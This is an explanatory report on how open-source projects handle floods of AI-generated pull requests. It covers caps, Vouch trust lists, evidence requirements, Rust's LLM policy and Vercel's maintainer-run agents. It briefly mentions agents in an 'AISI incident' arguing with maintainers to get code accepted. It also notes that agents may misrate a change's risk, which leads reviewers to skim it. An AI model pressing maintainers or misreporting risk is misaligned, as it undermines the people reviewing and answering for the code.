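GitHub's figures show the growth in pull requests but don't measure the effect of the limits. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month across the site in January 2023 and more than 90 million by the time of the post. These counts cover only accepted changes, so they don't show how many bad ones maintainers received. The evidence for the limits is comments from three projects. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, for example, says the cap has made the maintainers want to review pull requests again, but so far he only expects it to help with their backlog. Review times or the share of pull requests merged, before and after a project set a cap, would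 be much more useful.

### Asking for standing

The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, want to know that someone trusts a contributor before they accept the contributor's code. *Vouch* describes an experimental tool that Mitchell Hashimoto, Ghostty's creator, built for this. When somebody opens a pull request, the tool looks up their name in a list. If nobody has vouched for them, it can close the pull request automatically. A newcomer can open an issue or discussion first, and a collaborator who likes what they read can reply "vouch" to add the newcomer to the list. Replying "denounce" blocks the newcomer.

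Ghostty promises in its policy, quoted by Hora and colleagues, to put people who submit obvious AI slop on a public denouncement list that other projects may use. Projects can also share their lists of trusted people through Vouch.

Requiring contributors to be on a list of trusted people makes throwaway accounts of little use, because a banned person who comes back under a new name won't be on the list. If a project sets the tool to block only people somebody has denounced, a new name gets around the ban again. Sharing lists between projects also makes misbehaving riskier, since someone could lose access to several projects at once. But an unfair entry could follow a person to projects whose maintainers never saw the patch.

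GitHub places Vouch in the same tradition as the kernel's chain of sign-offs. In both, people extend trust to someone they know, and others rely on that trust. But a sign-off refers to one patch. A person who vouches for a contributor in March says nothing about the code that contributor sends in June, and possibly nobody has read that code.

Some policies apply stricter rules to people without a track record. The maintainers of Mypy, which checks Python code for type errors, close new contributors' pull requests that are mostly AI-generated with little human input. The Rust Project considered setting different standards for newcomers and members. Its developers thought this would make moderation much easier but rejected it because it would reinforce existing power structures and feel unfriendly to new contributors.

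### Asking for agreement or evidence first

Other projects want contributors to discuss a change before they write it. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, began requiring approval for significant changes after receiving AI-generated pull requests of a thousand lines for features nobody had requested. The team must now agree to the idea in an issue. Icechunk's *AI policy* also asks people to open an issue before they start a large AI-assisted change, so that maintainers can help decide whether it is worthwhile and how to structure it.

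An early discussion can prevent mistakes as well as unwanted features. If the author of the driver fix had first proposed rejecting short packets, someone on the mailing list might have pointed out that a few of them are valid. But this works only if maintainers take part in the discussion. Requiring just a link to an issue would achieve much less, because an agent can add the link without anyone having agreed to the idea.

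In a third group of rules, projects ask for evidence that the code works. Among the policy revisions that Hora and colleagues examined, one has the commit message "require proof that AI-assisted PRs actually work". Under DataFusion's guide, contributors should generally support a performance improvement with benchmark results. Newcomers can supply this evidence as easily as anyone else, because it doesn't depend on who they are.

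Requiring contributors to verify their changes helps only if maintainers check what they receive. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, mentions people who offered the command "git diff --check" as verification. The command looks for problems such as stray spaces and doesn't run the code. Apache Flink's maintainers warn that they will close AI-generated pull requests whose tests don't exercise the change, which suggests they have seen some.

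A project can run its own checks before review instead of relying on the submitter's evidence. According to Chiang, nobody at curl reviews a pull request until it has passed all 200 automated jobs. In January, Stenberg said these checks were why pull requests weren't a problem for curl, but that was before the surge in AI-written ones that he described in his weekly email of 24 October.

The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, ask for evidence that a person is involved. They label fully automated submissions "maybe automated" and close them after three days unless a real person responds. An agent that can argue with a maintainer, as the agents in the AISI incident did, could presumably pass this test too.

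### The Rust reviewers' right to say no

Rust's compiler developers also wanted to make it easier for reviewers to stop reading. Their *Proposal*, a draft of the rule, lists warning signs, including needlessly long descriptions, code unrelated to its stated purpose, and a submitter who has clearly misunderstood the code they are changing. A reviewer who sees these signs may ask for a simpler version, cut the description or close the pull request. Submitters may be unsure about part of a change, as long as they say so.

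Like the kernel's guidelines, the rule mainly gives reviewers something to cite when they reject a contribution. It also applies to human-written code, so they don't have to prove that AI was involved.

In practice the rule was too vague. Nelson, who wrote its successor, says that enforcement was inconsistent and that contributors couldn't find the rules published anywhere. In August 2026, when Rust's main repository had 1,281 open pull requests, five of the project's teams adopted a stricter policy for it. Contributors may submit code that an LLM originally created only if they have arranged the submission in advance and the code is non-critical, well tested and well reviewed. Reviewers can close anything that breaks the policy, "no questions asked", but should direct the author to a channel for mentoring.

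The new policy also handles suspected LLM use differently from most. Authors have to state whether they used an LLM, and reviewers aren't expected to work it out. A reviewer who doubts the answer reports it privately to the moderators and must not accuse the author, because "style is not evidence". This should protect honest contributors whose writing resembles a chatbot's.

Under Nelson's policy, nobody at Rust has to review LLM-written code unless they volunteer, which makes it more likely that the reviewer is willing to do the work. If hardly anyone volunteers, the policy will be close to a ban on such code for most contributors.

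### Taking reports instead of code

A few projects have stopped accepting outside pull requests. The maintainers of PocketBase, a small database server, now let only existing collaborators open them, a restriction they call temporary and attribute to "recent LLM spam". Others can propose a fix by opening an issue or discussion with a link to their own copy of the code.

tldraw, a drawing library, and Flue, a framework for building agents, also refuse code from outsiders, as MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports. At Flue every outside pull request is closed automatically and becomes an issue (if it reports or fixes a bug) or a discussion (if it proposes a feature). The maintainers keep the idea and decide for themselves how to build it.

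These projects no longer have to decide whether a stranger's sign-off means anything, because the maintainers already know the people who submit code. Outsiders can still help by explaining what is wrong, but this becomes harder if a project also uses GitHub's option to close its issues. Chiang worries more about that option than about the limits on pull requests, since people who don't write code mainly report problems through issues.

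Refusing outside code contributions makes more sense now that maintainers can generate a fix themselves. As Andrew Lamb (2026) wrote on a mailing list in January, reviewers are more efficient when they use an LLM directly than when they send comments to a contributor who passes them to an LLM.

### When maintainers run the agents

Vercel, a web hosting company, has gone further with AI SDK, its library for building AI applications. By late June 2026, the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes the agents that the team built to deal with them, each with a single task.

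In July, for example, a user asked for a way to exclude certain websites from searches. One agent classified the issue as a feature request. A second wrote a short program to confirm that the feature was missing, then wrote a specification. A third wrote the code, opened a pull request and ran a real search with Wikipedia blocked to test the exclusion. A fourth reviewed the result and rated its risks as low or nonexistent. Lars Grammel then read the evidence, reviewed the code and merged it.

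After about four weeks, the agents were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests the team merged each week, and they accounted for more than 75% of the issues closed in July. Open issues fell from 1,022 to 844 (about 17%). Vercel reported these figures itself, in a post that also invites readers to deploy a version of the system on its platform. The figures don't show how many of the merged changes later caused problems, which would be a better measure of whether the checking was good enough.

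Accountability is easier to assign here than when a stranger's agent sends a patch, because the team chose the agents, can stop them, and has to live with the code. Grammel and Dodds write that every change still needs a person's approval because human accountability is the core of trust. In MacManus's article, Grammel adds that the team comes to trust a particular agent after seeing it successfully fix a certain kind of bug over time. Such a record is a better basis for trust than most submitters can offer.

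Still, only one person, a member of the team, reads the code under this arrangement. With an outside contribution, both the submitter and the maintainer are supposed to check it. The agents also influence how closely the team member reads, because they supply a risk assessment and reviewers are meant to match their effort to the risk. If an agent wrongly rates a change as harmless, the reviewer may give it only a quick look.

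Lamb has seen something similar at DataFusion. He writes that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests seemingly based only on a coding agent's approval, and that code quality has suffered.

Maintainers of Astro, a web framework, involve another person earlier. Their agents reproduce a reported bug and suggest a fix, then send the fix to the user who reported the bug to confirm that it works before any maintainer looks at it. That user has a stake in whether the fix works, but can confirm only that their own problem is gone. For example, someone whose computer crashed on empty packets would approve the driver fix if they had never received one of the short packets it discards.

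Few policies clearly cover the project's own automation. The Autoware Foundation, which develops software for self-driving vehicles, applies its AI policy to both new contributors and long-time maintainers, but exempts automation that the project has approved. Anyone who wants to add more must first propose it to the maintainers of the affected code, which at least identifies who agreed to it. Fedora's rule would assign accountability more directly, because it holds the person who authorises an automated action accountable for it.

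### What newcomers lose

Many of these measures make it harder for an honest newcomer to get a first change accepted. If a student opens a GitHub account, finds a bug in DataFusion while reading the code, writes the fix by hand and tests it for a week, the fix still meets none of Lamb's four criteria unless another contributor approves it. Lamb acknowledges this chicken-and-egg problem but is confident that motivated people will find a way. GitHub concedes that restrictions can disproportionately affect first-time contributors acting in good faith, and says it made them optional for this reason.

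A track record is also becoming easier to fake. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) describes how someone can ask Claude to list interesting projects, find problems in them and open pull requests, all to impress employers. One recent contributor had done almost nothing on GitHub from late 2018 until a couple of weeks before, yet their account would meet any reasonable minimum age. A rule based on account age or past activity can therefore exclude a careful student and admit someone who has never read their own patches.

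The larger harm may come later, if fewer newcomers become maintainers. Nelson says people at Rust used to treat a pull request as a sign that its author wanted to join the community and learn from more experienced members. They can no longer assume this, and reviewers have less reason to teach an author they never expect to hear from again.

Lamb thinks open source matters less as a place to learn, because AI tools now teach programming better and faster than an overworked maintainer can. That may be true of learning a programming language, but maintaining a project also requires knowing why its code is the way it is and earning the trust of the people who work on it, and a chatbot is less help with those.

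Reviewing other people's changes could give newcomers another way to start contributing. DataFusion's guide encourages contributors who are waiting for a review to help review someone else's change, because doing so teaches them the codebase and reviewers are the project's scarcest resource. Chiang would like projects to recognise reviewing, writing tests that reproduce a problem and describing problems clearly as contributions. People could do all of this carelessly with AI too, but a poor review is probably easier to ignore than a poor patch.

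Nobody appears to have studied how much any of these measures affects newcomers. Afroz and colleagues found that projects merged a much smaller share of one-time contributors' pull requests in 2025 than expected from earlier patterns, but that was before GitHub introduced its new controls. A useful study would follow first-time contributors before and after a project adopted a cap or a vouching system, and count how many were still contributing a year later. Rust's developers hope their new policy will show whether people who use LLMs are learning and coming back, but they haven't reported any results yet.

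### Harm from trusted accounts

Limits on strangers also do little to protect a project from people it already trusts. Chiang points out that the malicious releases in two major attacks came from trusted developers' accounts. One attack was the XZ back door, whose author had spent years earning the project's trust. The other was Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages. Chiang concludes that tighter limits deal with the volume of contributions, but that projects also need more code reviewers and better control over permissions.

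A vouching system would probably have let in the XZ attacker, whom the maintainers had good reason to trust. GitHub's automatic exemptions have the same weakness on a smaller scale, because an attacker can qualify for one by getting a few harmless fixes merged or taking over an old account.

The developers of GRASS, a program for analysing maps and other geographic data, left the bypass list empty when they turned on the cap on open pull requests per user in August 2026. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, explained that the project would still have some protection if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account. The cap would stop a hijacker from flooding the project with pull requests, but a reviewer would still have to notice if one of them was malicious.
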